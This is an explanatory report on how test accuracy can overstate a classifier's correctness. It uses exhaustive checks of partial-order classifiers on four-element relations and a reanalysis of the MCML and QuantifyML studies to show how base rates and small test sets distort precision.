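# Why test-set accuracy can overstate a classifier's correctness, and how to check the whole input space

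## What does test accuracy measure, and what would it mean to be right on every input?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that report whether a photograph of a road shows a pedestrian crossing it. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers fit a collection of examples with known labels, called the training set. The developer then runs the classifier on the test set, which consists of other labelled examples kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is its test accuracy. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

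Test accuracy is the share of a sample of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. The sample is usually far smaller than the input space, the set of all inputs the classifier could receive, and a score of 99% on the sample doesn't establish how accurate the classifier is on the rest. Normally the rest can't be checked, as with photographs, which are too numerous to list and have no formula that gives the correct label for each one. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) gives the example of whether an image shows a panda, which has no mathematical definition and so has to be judged by a human. Other tasks have a specification, an exact rule such as a formula or program that determines the correct label of every input. If a task has a specification and a finite input space, a classifier's errors can in principle be counted exactly.

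In *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties*, Usman, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary classifiers on properties they could write down exactly. These specifications already gave the right answer for every input, so the classifiers weren't needed for the task itself, but their test scores could be compared with their correctness over the whole input space. The researchers also hoped that learned classifiers might serve as checks while a complex system runs, since programmers often find it hard to write out such a system's properties correctly.

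### A task with 65,536 inputs

A version of this kind of task small enough for anyone to check at home makes a good running example. Its inputs are relations on four elements, numbered 1 to 4. For each ordered pair (i, j), a relation either holds from i to j or does not. A four-by-four table of bits records the relation, with a 1 in row i, column j when it holds from i to j. Reading the table row by row gives a string of 16 bits. Every such string describes a relation, so the input space has 2^16 = 65,536 members.

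The classifier must answer "yes" when the relation is a partial order and "no" otherwise. A partial order is an ordering that may leave some pairs unordered, like the steps of a recipe, where the cook must chop the onions before frying them but can put the rice on at any point. The textbook specification has three conditions:

- Reflexive: the relation holds from every element to itself.
- Antisymmetric: between two different elements, it never holds in both directions.
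- Transitive: if it holds from i to j and from j to k, it holds from i to k.

The string 1111 0111 0011 0001 represents the ordinary "less than or equal to" relation on the numbers 1 to 4, and it passes. Changing its fourth bit to 0 means that 1 no longer comes before 4, although 1 still comes before 2 and 2 before 4. The relation is then no longer transitive, so changing one of the sixteen bits flips the correct label.

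Of the 65,536 strings, 219 are partial orders. Reflexivity forces the four diagonal bits to 1, which leaves 2^12 = 4,096 strings. Antisymmetry allows three of the four possible settings for each of the six pairs of distinct elements, which leaves 3^6 = 729. Transitivity rules out another 510. The remaining 219 match the count for four elements in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements*.

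Usman and colleagues use the name "PartialOrder" for a property that is looser than the textbook definition of a partial order, which they call "NonStrictOrder". Their "PartialOrder" puts no condition on the diagonal, so each of the six diagonal bits for a set of six elements can be 0 or 1. Their count for six elements is therefore 8,321,472, which is the textbook count of 130,023 multiplied by 2^6.

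### Counting the errors

An input on which the classifier and the specification give different labels is a disagreement. Disagreements come in two kinds, and so do agreements, which makes four counts:

- True positives (TP): the classifier answers "yes" and the correct label is "yes".
- False positives (FP): the classifier answers "yes" and the correct label is "no".
- True negatives (TN): the classifier answers "no" and the correct label is "no".
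- False negatives (FN): the classifier answers "no" and the correct label is "yes".

The usual scores are all ratios of these:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all inputs with the right label.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted inputs that deserved it.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive inputs that the classifier accepts.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall both are. An equivalent form is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
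- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts.

People normally compute these on a test set. With 65,536 inputs and a specification, a short loop computes them on everything. In Python, with `classifier` standing for whatever program is under examination:

```python
from itertools import product

def is_partial_order(bits):
    r = lambda i, j: bits[4*i + j]
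    e = range(4)
    reflexive = all(r(i, i) for i in e)
    antisymmetric = all(not (r(i, j) and r(j, i))
                        for i in e for j in e if i != j)
    transitive = all(r(i, k) or not (r(i, j) and r(j, k))
                     for i in e for j in e for k in e)
    return reflexive and antisymmetric and transitive

tp = fp = tn = fn = 0
for bits in product((0, 1), repeat=16):
    truth, answer = is_partial_order(bits), classifier(bits)
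    if answer and truth:   tp += 1
    elif answer:           fp += 1
    elif truth:            fn += 1
    else:                  tn += 1
```

For a small classifier a laptop finishes this in seconds, and the four totals carry no sampling error at all.

Accuracy alone can still mislead, as two classifiers that need no training illustrate. One answers "no" to every input. The other checks reflexivity and antisymmetry correctly but ignores transitivity, so it accepts all 729 strings that meet the first two conditions.

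| | Always "no" | Ignores transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 219 |
| False positives | 0 | 510 |
| True negatives | 65,317 | 64,807 |
| False negatives | 219 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.67% | 99.22% |
| Precision | undefined (0/0) | 30.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0.78% |

The classifier that never finds a partial order has the highest accuracy. The one that finds all of them comes second, but seven in ten of the inputs it accepts are not partial orders, even though its false-positive rate is under 1%. Both results come from the low base rate, the share of inputs whose correct label is "yes". Only 219 of the 65,536 inputs are positive, or about a third of one percent, so almost all of the accuracy comes from negatives, most of which are easy to classify. Usman and colleagues prefer precision, recall and F1 for this reason. They also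 worried that a learning algorithm might learn to always answer "no" if its examples were overwhelmingly negative, so they gave their models equal numbers of positives and negatives.

### Four things "accuracy" can mean

So far, accuracy has meant the share of all 65,536 inputs that the classifier gets right. In most of machine learning it means something else, and four quantities go by that name or a similar one. We write D for the set of disagreements because all four depend on the classifier only through D.

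Test accuracy is the share of the examples in one particular test set that fall outside D. It's a fact about those examples.

Expected accuracy is the probability that a new input from the same source as the test set falls outside D, the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. The source is a probability distribution over possible inputs, usually written μ, so expected accuracy is 1 − μ(D). This is what people generally hope a test score reflects. NIST, the US standards agency, noticed that reports often don't make clear which kind of accuracy they mean. Its *New Report* (February 2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed questions of a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two need different error bars even when the reported accuracy is the same.

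Whole-space accuracy is the share of all possible inputs that fall outside D, or 1 − |D|/N for N inputs. It equals expected accuracy when μ gives every input the same probability, but the inputs a classifier receives in use may not be equally likely. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this kind of average for a model with 64^4 valid inputs, about 16.8 million, and its brute-force method runs the model on every one. Its proofs also bound the model's performance separately on parts of the input space, and those bounds imply a bound for any distribution over the valid inputs. Similarly, with a complete list of disagreements in the four-element task, anyone can calculate expected accuracy for any μ by adding up the probabilities of the listed inputs and subtracting the total from 1, which isn't possible with the whole-space percentage alone.

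Correctness on every input means that D is empty, so a classifier that is right on 99.99% of inputs falls short. Kawamoto describes "total correctness" as performance that holds for every possible test dataset, and sets it aside as intractable to test in practice. Testing it is feasible in the four-element task because every dataset, including one that an adversary picks, draws on the same 65,536 strings. A classifier with no disagreements on those strings is therefore correct on every dataset.

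Test accuracy and whole-space accuracy can differ widely even when both are calculated correctly. If a test set comes from a source that supplies partial orders half the time, the always-"no" classifier has an expected accuracy of 50% on it, but its accuracy over the whole input space is 99.67%.

### What a random test set guarantees

Suppose we fix a classifier, then draw test inputs independently from μ and label them correctly. The test accuracy is then an unbiased estimate of the classifier's expected accuracy under μ, meaning that the two are equal when we average test accuracy over all the test sets we could have drawn. As Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) point out in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, this holds for a test set of any size. It also holds for any classifier and any size of input space, which is why testing is so useful.

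Test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the expected accuracy p, but a score from m test examples typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). For p = 99%, that is 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.7 with 200. Small test sets are common. Eve and colleagues looked at the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 samples in total, before any split into training and test sets.

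It also matters that the classifier is fixed before the test set is used. Developers often try many models on one test set and keep the one that scores best, so its score is partly luck. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the test error of a model chosen this way understates the true error, sometimes substantially. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that if k models are chosen without reference to the n test points, all the estimates are accurate to within roughly √(log k / n). For 100 models and 10,000 points, that is about 2 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. If the developer uses earlier scores to build later models, a simple strategy can push the bias up to about √(k/n), or 10 points for the same numbers. That is a bad case, however, and replication studies cited in the same paper suggest that popular benchmarks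 have held up fairly well after years of reuse.

Even a large, fresh, properly drawn test set provides a guarantee only for μ, the distribution it was drawn from. Kawamoto illustrates this with an imagined pedestrian detector whose recall is 0.95 on photographs from sunny days and 0.8 on photographs from snowy ones. A test set of sunny photographs would estimate the 0.95 very well but would not measure the 0.8. If μ never produces inputs from some region of the input space, test accuracy gives no information about that region.

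The guarantee also doesn't tell a user whether any particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap. It defines a model as α-correct if it gives the right answer with probability at least α on an input drawn from μ, which is only an average. A guarantee for all inputs is a worst-case guarantee, and a sample rarely provides one. Suppose a classifier for the four-element task is wrong on exactly one of the 65,536 possible strings. A test of 1,000 strings drawn uniformly at random will miss that string about 98.5% of the time, and the classifier will get a perfect score. Whether the error matters depends on the use. It hardly changes the average accuracy, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep probing the classifier until they find it.

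### How fast the space grows

Checking every input, where possible, settles all of this. A relation on n elements takes n² bits, so there are 2^(n²) possible inputs. Each added element multiplies that number by a larger factor: 512 from four elements to five, 2,048 from five to six, and 8,192 from six to seven. The counts of partial orders below come from OEIS, and the times assume a machine that checks a million inputs a second.

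| Elements | Bits | Possible inputs | Partial orders | Inputs per partial order | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 219 | 299 | 0.07 seconds |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 4,231 | about 7,900 | 34 seconds |
| 6 | 36 | 68,719,476,736 | 130,023 | about 529,000 | 19 hours |
| 7 | 49 | 562,949,953,421,312 | 6,129,859 | about 92 million | 18 years |

As the number of elements grows, there are more partial orders, but they make up a much smaller share of all inputs. At seven elements, a classifier that always answers "no" has a whole-space accuracy of 99.999999% even though it identifies no partial orders.

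Listing every input for seven elements would take eighteen years on one machine but about a week on a thousand, so it is feasible but needs a lot of computing. The largest task that Usman and colleagues set has 20 elements and 2^400 inputs, which no hardware will ever list. They used model counting, which computes how many inputs satisfy a logical formula without visiting them one at a time.

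## What happened when trained models were compared with a specification on every input?

Usman, Wang and colleagues presented their method, MCML ("Model Counting meets Machine Learning"), at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2020. Using it, they found decision trees that scored almost perfectly on test sets but were wrong about most of the inputs they accepted. A second study in 2021 made the same comparison for relations on four elements and added neural networks. Its inputs are the 65,536 strings of the running example, so its percentages can be converted into numbers of strings.

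### How MCML trained and tested its models

The study covered 16 properties that a relation on n elements either has or lacks. Some impose a single condition, such as Reflexive, Antisymmetric, Transitive and Irreflexive (the relation never holds from an element to itself). Others combine conditions, such as StrictOrder (irreflexive and transitive), PreOrder (reflexive and transitive) and TotalOrder (a partial order that leaves no pair unordered). A further group describes functions, in which each element relates to exactly one element. The researchers wrote every property in Alloy, a language for specifying software designs, whose analyzer can list all the relations of a given size that have a given property.

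That list supplied the positive examples. The researchers could shorten it by symmetry breaking, which keeps only some of the relations that differ just in how their elements are named. For example, "1 comes before 2, and nothing else is ordered" and "3 comes before 4, and nothing else is ordered" are different bit strings with the same structure, so one can represent both. For the negative examples, they drew an equal number of random relations that lacked the property.

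The researchers trained six standard types of model on these datasets: decision trees, random forests, two kinds of boosted trees, support vector machines and small neural networks. They also varied the share of the data used for training from 75% down to 1%, and used the rest for testing.

The test results made the properties look easy to learn. On PartialOrder, the looser property that puts no condition on the diagonal, all six types of model had test accuracy of at least 0.94. A decision tree trained on 1% of the data scored 0.98 on the other 99%.

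Only the decision trees were checked on the whole input space, so we can't tell from this study how the other five types would have done. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no checks. For these tasks, each check looks at one bit, and the result determines which bit to check next, until the path ends at a leaf with a label. All strings that reach the same leaf get the same label, however few of them were in the training data. On 16-bit strings, a leaf reached after five checks covers 2^11 = 2,048 strings. A tree's simple structure also makes it easy to turn into the logical formula that model counting requires.

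### Precision fell much further than accuracy

The table shows the decision trees' precision on the test set and over the whole input space. The two PartialOrder rows come from separate experiments in which the researchers prepared the data differently.

| Property | Test precision | Whole-space precision |
|---|---|---|
| PartialOrder, first experiment | 0.9936 | 0.0059 |
| PartialOrder, second experiment | 0.9879 | 0.2407 |
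| Antisymmetric | 0.9996 | 0.9935 |
| Reflexive | 1 | 1 |
| Irreflexive | 1 | 1 |

In the first PartialOrder experiment, about 1 in 170 of the inputs the tree accepted was a partial order. In the second, it was about 1 in 4. For TotalOrder, precision over the whole input space was close to zero. Only 720 of the 68.7 billion relations on six elements are total orders, so a classifier that found all 720 but also accepted one in a million of the negatives would have a precision of about 1%.

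Reflexive and Irreflexive are easy because only the diagonal matters. On four elements, a tree can test reflexivity correctly by checking the four diagonal bits in turn, without using the other 12. It answers "no" at the first 0 and "yes" if there isn't one. The test for irreflexivity is the same, except that it looks for a 1 instead of a 0.

Antisymmetry needs a far bigger tree. It involves all 12 off-diagonal bits, which form six pairs, and a correct tree for four elements needs at least 64 "yes" leaves. Choosing exactly one direction for each pair gives 2^6 = 64 antisymmetric relations, and each needs its own leaf. Any two of them have opposite directions for at least one pair, so a leaf that covered both would have to leave both bits of that pair unchecked. It would then also accept a relation that holds in both directions, which isn't antisymmetric. The MCML tree for Antisymmetry was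 still close to perfect, so training can produce a nearly correct tree even for a property that needs a large one.

Whole-space accuracy mostly stayed above 0.96, even for properties where precision collapsed. The always-"no" classifier is a better baseline for judging these accuracies than 50%. It is wrong on every actual positive, so it makes TP + FN errors, while the trained model makes FP + FN. The trained model is therefore less accurate whenever FP is greater than TP, that is, whenever its precision is below one half. Both PartialOrder trees were less accurate over the whole input space than a program that rejects everything, although unlike that program they did find partial orders.

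### One tree with a perfect test score

In *QuantifyML*, Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2021) extended the method to neural networks and to classifiers with more than two labels. Their tool translates a trained model into a C program and then into a logical formula. Their model counters couldn't handle neural networks with more than 16 inputs, so they compared trees with networks only on relations over four elements. They considered 11 of the relational properties, reported results for nine, and trained both kinds of model on the same data.

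The decision tree for NonStrictOrder, the textbook partial order of the running example, scored 1.0000 on the test set for accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Over all 65,536 strings, its recall was still 1, but its accuracy was 0.9721 and its precision 0.1069.

These figures are enough to recover the four counts. There are 219 partial orders, and a recall of 1 means that the tree accepts all of them. If they make up 0.1069 of what it accepts, it accepts 219 / 0.1069, or about 2,048 strings. The other counts follow:

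- True positives: 219
- False positives: 2,048 − 219 = 1,829
- True negatives: 65,317 − 1,829 = 63,488
- False negatives: 0

These counts match the reported accuracy, since (219 + 63,488) / 65,536 = 0.9721. They also mean that nearly nine in ten of the strings this tree accepts are not partial orders.

Transitivity can't be the only condition the tree failed to learn. Only 510 strings are reflexive and antisymmetric but not transitive, so even if the tree accepts all of them, its other 1,319 false positives must break reflexivity or antisymmetry. The trained tree's precision of 10.7% is between those of two hand-written rules. A rule that checks only the diagonal would accept 4,096 strings, with a precision of 5.3%. The rule from the previous section that ignores transitivity accepts 729, with a precision of 30%.

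The tree could get a perfect test score because the test set was very small. The neural network for the same property had a test accuracy of 0.9773, a precision of 0.9583 and a recall of 1. The smallest test set that fits those numbers has 44 examples, with 23 true positives, 1 false positive and 20 true negatives. That is about a tenth of 438, the size of a dataset with all 219 partial orders and an equal number of negatives. The PreOrder scores also fit a test set with a tenth of the data. If the test set did have 44 examples, the tree was tested on only 21 negatives. Its false-positive rate over the whole space is 2.8%, and a classifier with that rate would classify 21 randomly drawn negatives correctly about 55% of the time.

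### Rankings on the test set and over the whole space

The following table gives accuracy and precision for NonStrictOrder and six of the other properties. "Tree" is the decision tree and "network" is the neural network.

| Property and model | Test accuracy | Whole-space accuracy | Test precision | Whole-space precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NonStrictOrder, tree | 1.0000 | 0.9721 | 1.0000 | 0.1069 |
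| NonStrictOrder, network | 0.9773 | 0.9054 | 0.9583 | 0.0338 |
| StrictOrder, tree | 0.9545 | 0.9721 | 0.9200 | 0.1069 |
| StrictOrder, network | 0.9545 | 0.9409 | 0.9200 | 0.0535 |
| PreOrder, tree | 1.0000 | 0.9693 | 1.0000 | 0.1499 |
| PreOrder, network | 0.9577 | 0.8825 | 0.9302 | 0.0433 |
| PartialOrder, tree | 0.9957 | 0.9919 | 0.9916 | 0.8690 |
| PartialOrder, network | 0.7803 | 0.8303 | 0.8367 | 0.2002 |
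| Transitive, tree | 0.9850 | 0.9799 | 0.9810 | 0.7524 |
| Transitive, network | 0.7722 | 0.7903 | 0.8063 | 0.1864 |
| Antisymmetric, tree | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Antisymmetric, network | 0.8058 | 0.7614 | 0.7520 | 0.4211 |
| Reflexive, tree and network | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Both models for Irreflexive were also perfect throughout.

On StrictOrder, the tree and the network tied on all four test measures. Over the whole input space, both models accept all 219 strict orders, but the tree wrongly accepts 1,829 strings and the network about 3,870. The network therefore accepts about 4,090 strings in total, close to the 4,096 that a rule checking only the diagonal would accept. The tree makes fewer than half as many errors as the network, but a developer who saw only the test scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

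Test accuracy also differed between two trees that have the same scores on the whole input space. The StrictOrder tree had the lowest test accuracy of any tree, 0.9545, and the NonStrictOrder tree had a perfect 1.0000, a gap of two examples on a test set of 44. On the whole space, each tree accepts all 219 positives along with 1,829 negatives. The two tasks differ only in the diagonal bits, which are 0 in a strict order and 1 in a non-strict one.

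The NonStrictOrder tree scored 1.0000 on its test set and the PartialOrder tree scored 0.9957, but over the whole input space the PartialOrder tree had much higher precision, 0.8690 against 0.1069. The comparison is not quite fair, because PartialOrder leaves the diagonal free and so has 16 times as many positives, 3,504 in all. That raises its base rate and, in a balanced dataset built from all the positives, gives the tree far more examples to learn from. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the tree with the higher test score is the better one.

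Some models had higher accuracy over the whole space than on the test set. The StrictOrder tree rose from 0.9545 to 0.9721, the PartialOrder network from 0.7803 to 0.8303, and the Transitive network from 0.7722 to 0.7903. These models were not better classifiers than they had seemed, because all three lost most of their precision over the whole space. The PartialOrder network's precision fell from 0.8367 to 0.2002. Accuracy could still rise because whole-space accuracy depends mainly on the negatives.

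Recall, by contrast, barely changed for any model in the table. The largest change was for the PartialOrder network, from 0.7051 to 0.7260. For these properties, the test sets gave a good estimate of how many positive inputs a model would find, but a very poor estimate of how many negative inputs it would also accept.

Overall, the trees did better than the networks, and every network except the two for Reflexive and Irreflexive had a whole-space precision below one half. These results come from particular small models trained with the widely used libraries scikit-learn and Keras. They don't establish how neural networks perform in general, or what later and larger ones could learn from the same examples.

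### Networks built from the specification

In *Designing Neural Networks Using Logical Specs* (2020), Singh, Vasic and Khurshid built neural networks directly from Alloy specifications, without any training data. They were motivated partly by the poor whole-space results of MCML. Their work gives good reason to doubt that networks do badly on these properties because no network of that kind can represent them.

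Their method starts with the standard translation of an Alloy property, for a fixed number of elements, into a formula of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. It then replaces each gate with a tiny neural network that behaves identically and connects these networks. The researchers found the tiny networks with an automated search over weights of −1, 0 and 1. The search picks a set of weights, and a solver checks for an input on which the network and the gate differ. If the solver finds one, the next set of weights must produce the correct output for that input. Otherwise, the network matches the gate on every input. If no weights work, the search repeats with a larger network.

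A relation on two elements is a table of four bits. The property Function requires exactly one 1 in each row, so exactly one of bits 1 and 2 must be 1, and exactly one of bits 3 and 4. The network built from ordinary gates has four layers after the input. Singh and colleagues then added a gate for "exactly one of these is true", which removed one layer and six neurons. For ten elements, the new gate cut the number of layers by two thirds and the number of connections by 93%, and the network gave its answers 20 times faster.

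These networks agree with the specification on every input of the chosen size, because each step of the construction preserves the meaning of the formula. So feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops, can represent such properties exactly. This doesn't prove that the networks in the 2021 study could have done so, since those had a different shape. Decision trees certainly can, because a tree with enough leaves can represent any rule on a fixed number of bits, if necessary with one leaf for each input. Singh and colleagues didn't propose replacing training with their method, which requires a complete specification.

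### Later studies

Later studies of this question have mostly used other designs. The closest to MCML is *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (2026), which used Alloy and the same 16 properties to test graph neural networks. These networks take a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) as input and combine information from each node's neighbours. A relation is easy to represent as a graph, with a node for each element and an arrow for each pair on which the relation holds.

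The researchers generated 336 datasets of at least 10,000 labelled graphs each, half with a given property and half without it. In some datasets the graphs without the property were random, and in the rest they were near misses, made by changing one or two edges of a graph that had it. The study compared nine versions of the network, which differed in how they combined information from all the nodes into one answer. The researchers trained each version on graphs of a single size and tested it on graphs with 1 to 10 more nodes. They scored it by its average accuracy over those sizes, giving larger graphs more weight.

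With random negatives in both training and testing, most networks did well, and they were nearly perfect on the properties related to functions. The researchers then tested these networks on near misses, and scores on the function properties fell to around 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve on balanced data. Some other scores were higher, such as 0.85 on antisymmetry for one pooling method and 0.81 on irreflexivity for another. But for many properties, the earlier high scores had depended on the negatives being easy to tell apart from the positives.

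Training on near misses helped with some properties but not others. After this training, nearly all nine networks scored close to 1 on near misses for surjectivity (every element has at least one arrow pointing to it), and two scored close to 1 for equivalence relations. All nine stayed at about 0.5 for total orders, and the best score for NonStrictOrder was 0.57.

*Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* reached these results with sampled test sets, without counting over the whole input space. A test with harder negatives can expose a weakness that random negatives hide, even without a whole-space check, and it works at sizes where nobody could list all the inputs. But it can't provide the figures in the tables above. A score of 0.5 on near misses doesn't show what share of all accepted inputs is wrong, because near misses may be a tiny part of the input space or a large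 part of the errors. The tests also used larger graphs, whereas MCML and its successor trained and checked each model at one size.

Other researchers have scored models on complete lists of inputs for small logical tasks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), networks were trained on some of the 2^n inputs of a function on n bits and tested on all the rest. The test had no sampling error, since every input was in one set or the other. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026), networks counted as successful only if they matched the correct answer on every input. They were also trained on every input, so they only had to reproduce a complete table of answers, without working out any missing ones.

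*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) also used model counting, but to measure how much a model's output depends on particular inputs. The models were groups of decision trees that vote or add up their outputs. This kind of count compares a model's outputs with each other, so it doesn't require a specification of the correct labels.

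## Why did the test scores miss the errors?

The test scores of the MCML trees were mostly sound measurements, but the test inputs were a very different mix from the whole input space. The published tables are detailed enough to calculate how much of the lost precision this difference explains. Except for results credited to a named study, the calculations below are this report's reanalysis of those tables, not the work of Usman and colleagues. Many of the tables' whole-space figures come from ApproxMC, which estimates counts instead of computing them exactly, so small differences in the last digits mean little.

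### Half of the test inputs were positives

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N inputs there are πN positives, and the classifier accepts πrN of them. There are (1 − π)N negatives, and it wrongly accepts (1 − π)fN of those. Precision is the correct acceptances divided by all acceptances, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, precision is r / (r + f), where r is the fraction of positives the classifier accepts and f is the fraction of negatives it accepts. A classifier that accepts every positive and 1% of negatives then has a precision of 0.99. If only one input in 250 is positive, the same classifier has a precision of 0.29.

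We can try the formula on the MCML tree for PartialOrder trained without symmetry breaking, which had a test precision of 0.9879 and a whole-space precision of 0.2407. The researchers used the smallest size with at least 90,000 positives. PartialOrder has 3,504 positives on four elements and 135,392 on five, so its relations were on five elements. The base rate is therefore 135,392 / 2^25, or 0.40%.

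On the balanced test, precision is r / (r + f), so the implied false-positive rate is f = r(1 − precision) / precision = 0.9991 × 0.0121 / 0.9879, or 1.2%. A tree with that rate would wrongly accept about 409,000 of the 33.4 million negatives and correctly accept about 135,000 positives. Its precision would be 0.249, close to the 0.2407 that the researchers found by counting.

The same calculation works for other properties in that experiment:

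| Property | Elements | Base rate | False-positive rate implied by the test | Predicted precision | Counted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric | 5 | 1 in 18 | 0.04% | 0.9933 | 0.9935 |
| PartialOrder | 5 | 1 in 248 | 1.2% | 0.249 | 0.2407 |
| PreOrder | 6 | 1 in 328,000 | 0.26% | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| NonStrictOrder | 6 | 1 in 529,000 | 0.15% | 0.0013 | 0.0011 |
| StrictOrder | 6 | 1 in 529,000 | 0.21% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

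For these five properties, the test measured the tree's error rates correctly, and only the test set's class mix was unrepresentative. Anyone who knew the base rate could have used those error rates to predict the large drop in precision, without counting the tree's errors over the whole input space.

In this experiment, the trees did about as well on the whole space as the test had indicated. They wrongly accepted the same small share of negatives in both, but the whole space has vastly more negatives for each positive. This explanation differs from that of Usman and colleagues, who suggest that the trees are biased towards answering "yes", probably because they learned patterns that hold only in the training data.

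The Transitive row of the same table doesn't fit. Its test figures imply a precision of 0.94 over the whole space, but the counted value is 0.1588. The test figures match TotalOrder's to four decimals in all four columns, so they are probably a copying error, and the row isn't reliable for comparing test and whole-space scores. StrictOrder's test figures likewise match Surjective's, but they agree with StrictOrder's own count.

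Outside these studies, the true labels needed to check the formula are often missing. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had them for a program that looks for economic announcements from sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures. They compared its output on three sets of candidate dates with the official release calendars. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every candidate was a real announcement, so precision was 1.000 even though the program accepts about 36% of dates with no announcement. Precision was 0.910 on the first Fridays of each month, where 82% of candidates were real, and 0.183 on a set where only 10.5% were real. For that last set, the average of the first two results would have predicted a precision of 0.955, while the formula gives 0.177.

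Medicine has the same problem when researchers build a sample from equal numbers of patients with and without an outcome. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies. One study tested a model on 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of whom had self-harmed, and the model had a precision of 90%. Its recall was about ten times its false-positive rate, so at a base rate of 2% its precision would be 17%. Across the review, pooled false-positive rates were only 5% to 9%, but precision at realistic base rates was 6% to 17%. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are not accurate enough for screening.

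The base rate can also change which of two models is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a group of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the group's precision is 0.13 and the single detector's is 0.57, because the group's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. This reverses the paper's main comparison, where the group looked better.

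### A test with 21 negatives

Correcting for the base rate helps only if the test has measured the false-positive rate well. The test sets in *QuantifyML* for orders on four elements were probably too small for that, since the published scores fit 44 relations, 21 of them negative. With so few negatives, luck decides the score:

| Model | False-positive rate on all inputs | False positives expected among 21 negatives | False positives in the test |
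|---|---|---|---|
| NonStrictOrder, tree | 2.8% | 0.6 | 0 |
| StrictOrder, tree | 2.8% | 0.6 | 2 |
| StrictOrder, network | 5.9% | 1.2 | 2 |
| NonStrictOrder, network | 9.5% | 2.0 | 1 |

The two trees that Usman and colleagues trained have the same false-positive rate, so luck alone can explain why their test scores differed. A classifier with that rate has a 55% chance of making no errors on 21 random negatives and a 12% chance of making two or more. The PreOrder tree, which also had a perfect score, was probably tested on 31 negatives and had about a 38% chance of classifying them all correctly.

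Reweighting can't correct for a test this small. With no false positives among 21, the formula gives a precision of 1. With one it gives 0.066, and with two, 0.034. The NonStrictOrder tree's true precision was 0.107, between the first two values, so no possible test result would have led to a good estimate.

Most of the 21 negatives were also very easy. If the researchers drew them uniformly at random, as they did for MCML, only about one would be reflexive, and a classifier could reject the rest by checking the four diagonal bits. There would be a 28% chance that the test contained no reflexive negatives, and then a rule that checked only the diagonal would have scored perfectly.

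A larger test would have revealed these problems with very little extra work. Positives are scarce on four elements, but the specification can label as many random negatives as needed. On 1,000 random negatives, the NonStrictOrder tree would make about 28 errors, give or take 5. Correcting for the base rate would then usually give an estimated precision between 0.09 and 0.13.

For relations on six elements, adding more negatives helps less. Only one relation in 529,000 is a partial order in the textbook sense, so a tree's false-positive rate must be below about 1 in 529,000 for most of the relations it accepts to be partial orders. MCML's dataset for this property had about 130,000 negatives. A tree with exactly that false-positive rate would have a 78% chance of classifying all of them correctly.

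### The tested negatives and the counted ones came from different places

The most quoted MCML result, a fall in PartialOrder's precision from 0.9936 to 0.0059, comes from the experiment with symmetry breaking. In that experiment, the researchers counted only the six-element relations that satisfy Alloy's symmetry-breaking conditions. The reported scores imply a base rate of about 1 in 5,200 in that space. With that base rate and the test's false-positive rate of 0.64%, the formula gives a precision of 0.029. The base rate therefore accounts for most of the fall, but the counted precision is still only about a fifth of the predicted value.

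Usman and colleagues added the conditions to the count so that the counted relations would resemble those in the training data. This worked for the positives, which had come from Alloy's reduced list. The negatives had come from the full space of relations, so the test measured false positives on one population and the count measured them on another. The researchers also evaluated the same trees on the full space, which makes it possible to compare all three false-positive rates:

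| Property | Test set | Reduced space | Full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialOrder | 0.64% | 3.3% | 0.62% |
| Antisymmetric | 1.30% | 3.2% | 1.29% |
| NonStrictOrder | 0.11% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| Injective | 0.39% | 11.1% | 0.39% |
| Function | 0.72% | 0.76% | 0.78% |

On the full space, where the test negatives came from, the rates are close to those on the test. On the reduced space, they are about five times higher for PartialOrder and 28 times higher for Injective, but almost unchanged for Function. A likely reason is that symmetry breaking leaves relations with a typical arrangement of 0s and 1s. All the positives in the training data had that arrangement and most of the random negatives did not, so a tree could reject many negatives because they lacked it. That doesn't work in the reduced space, where the negatives have it too.

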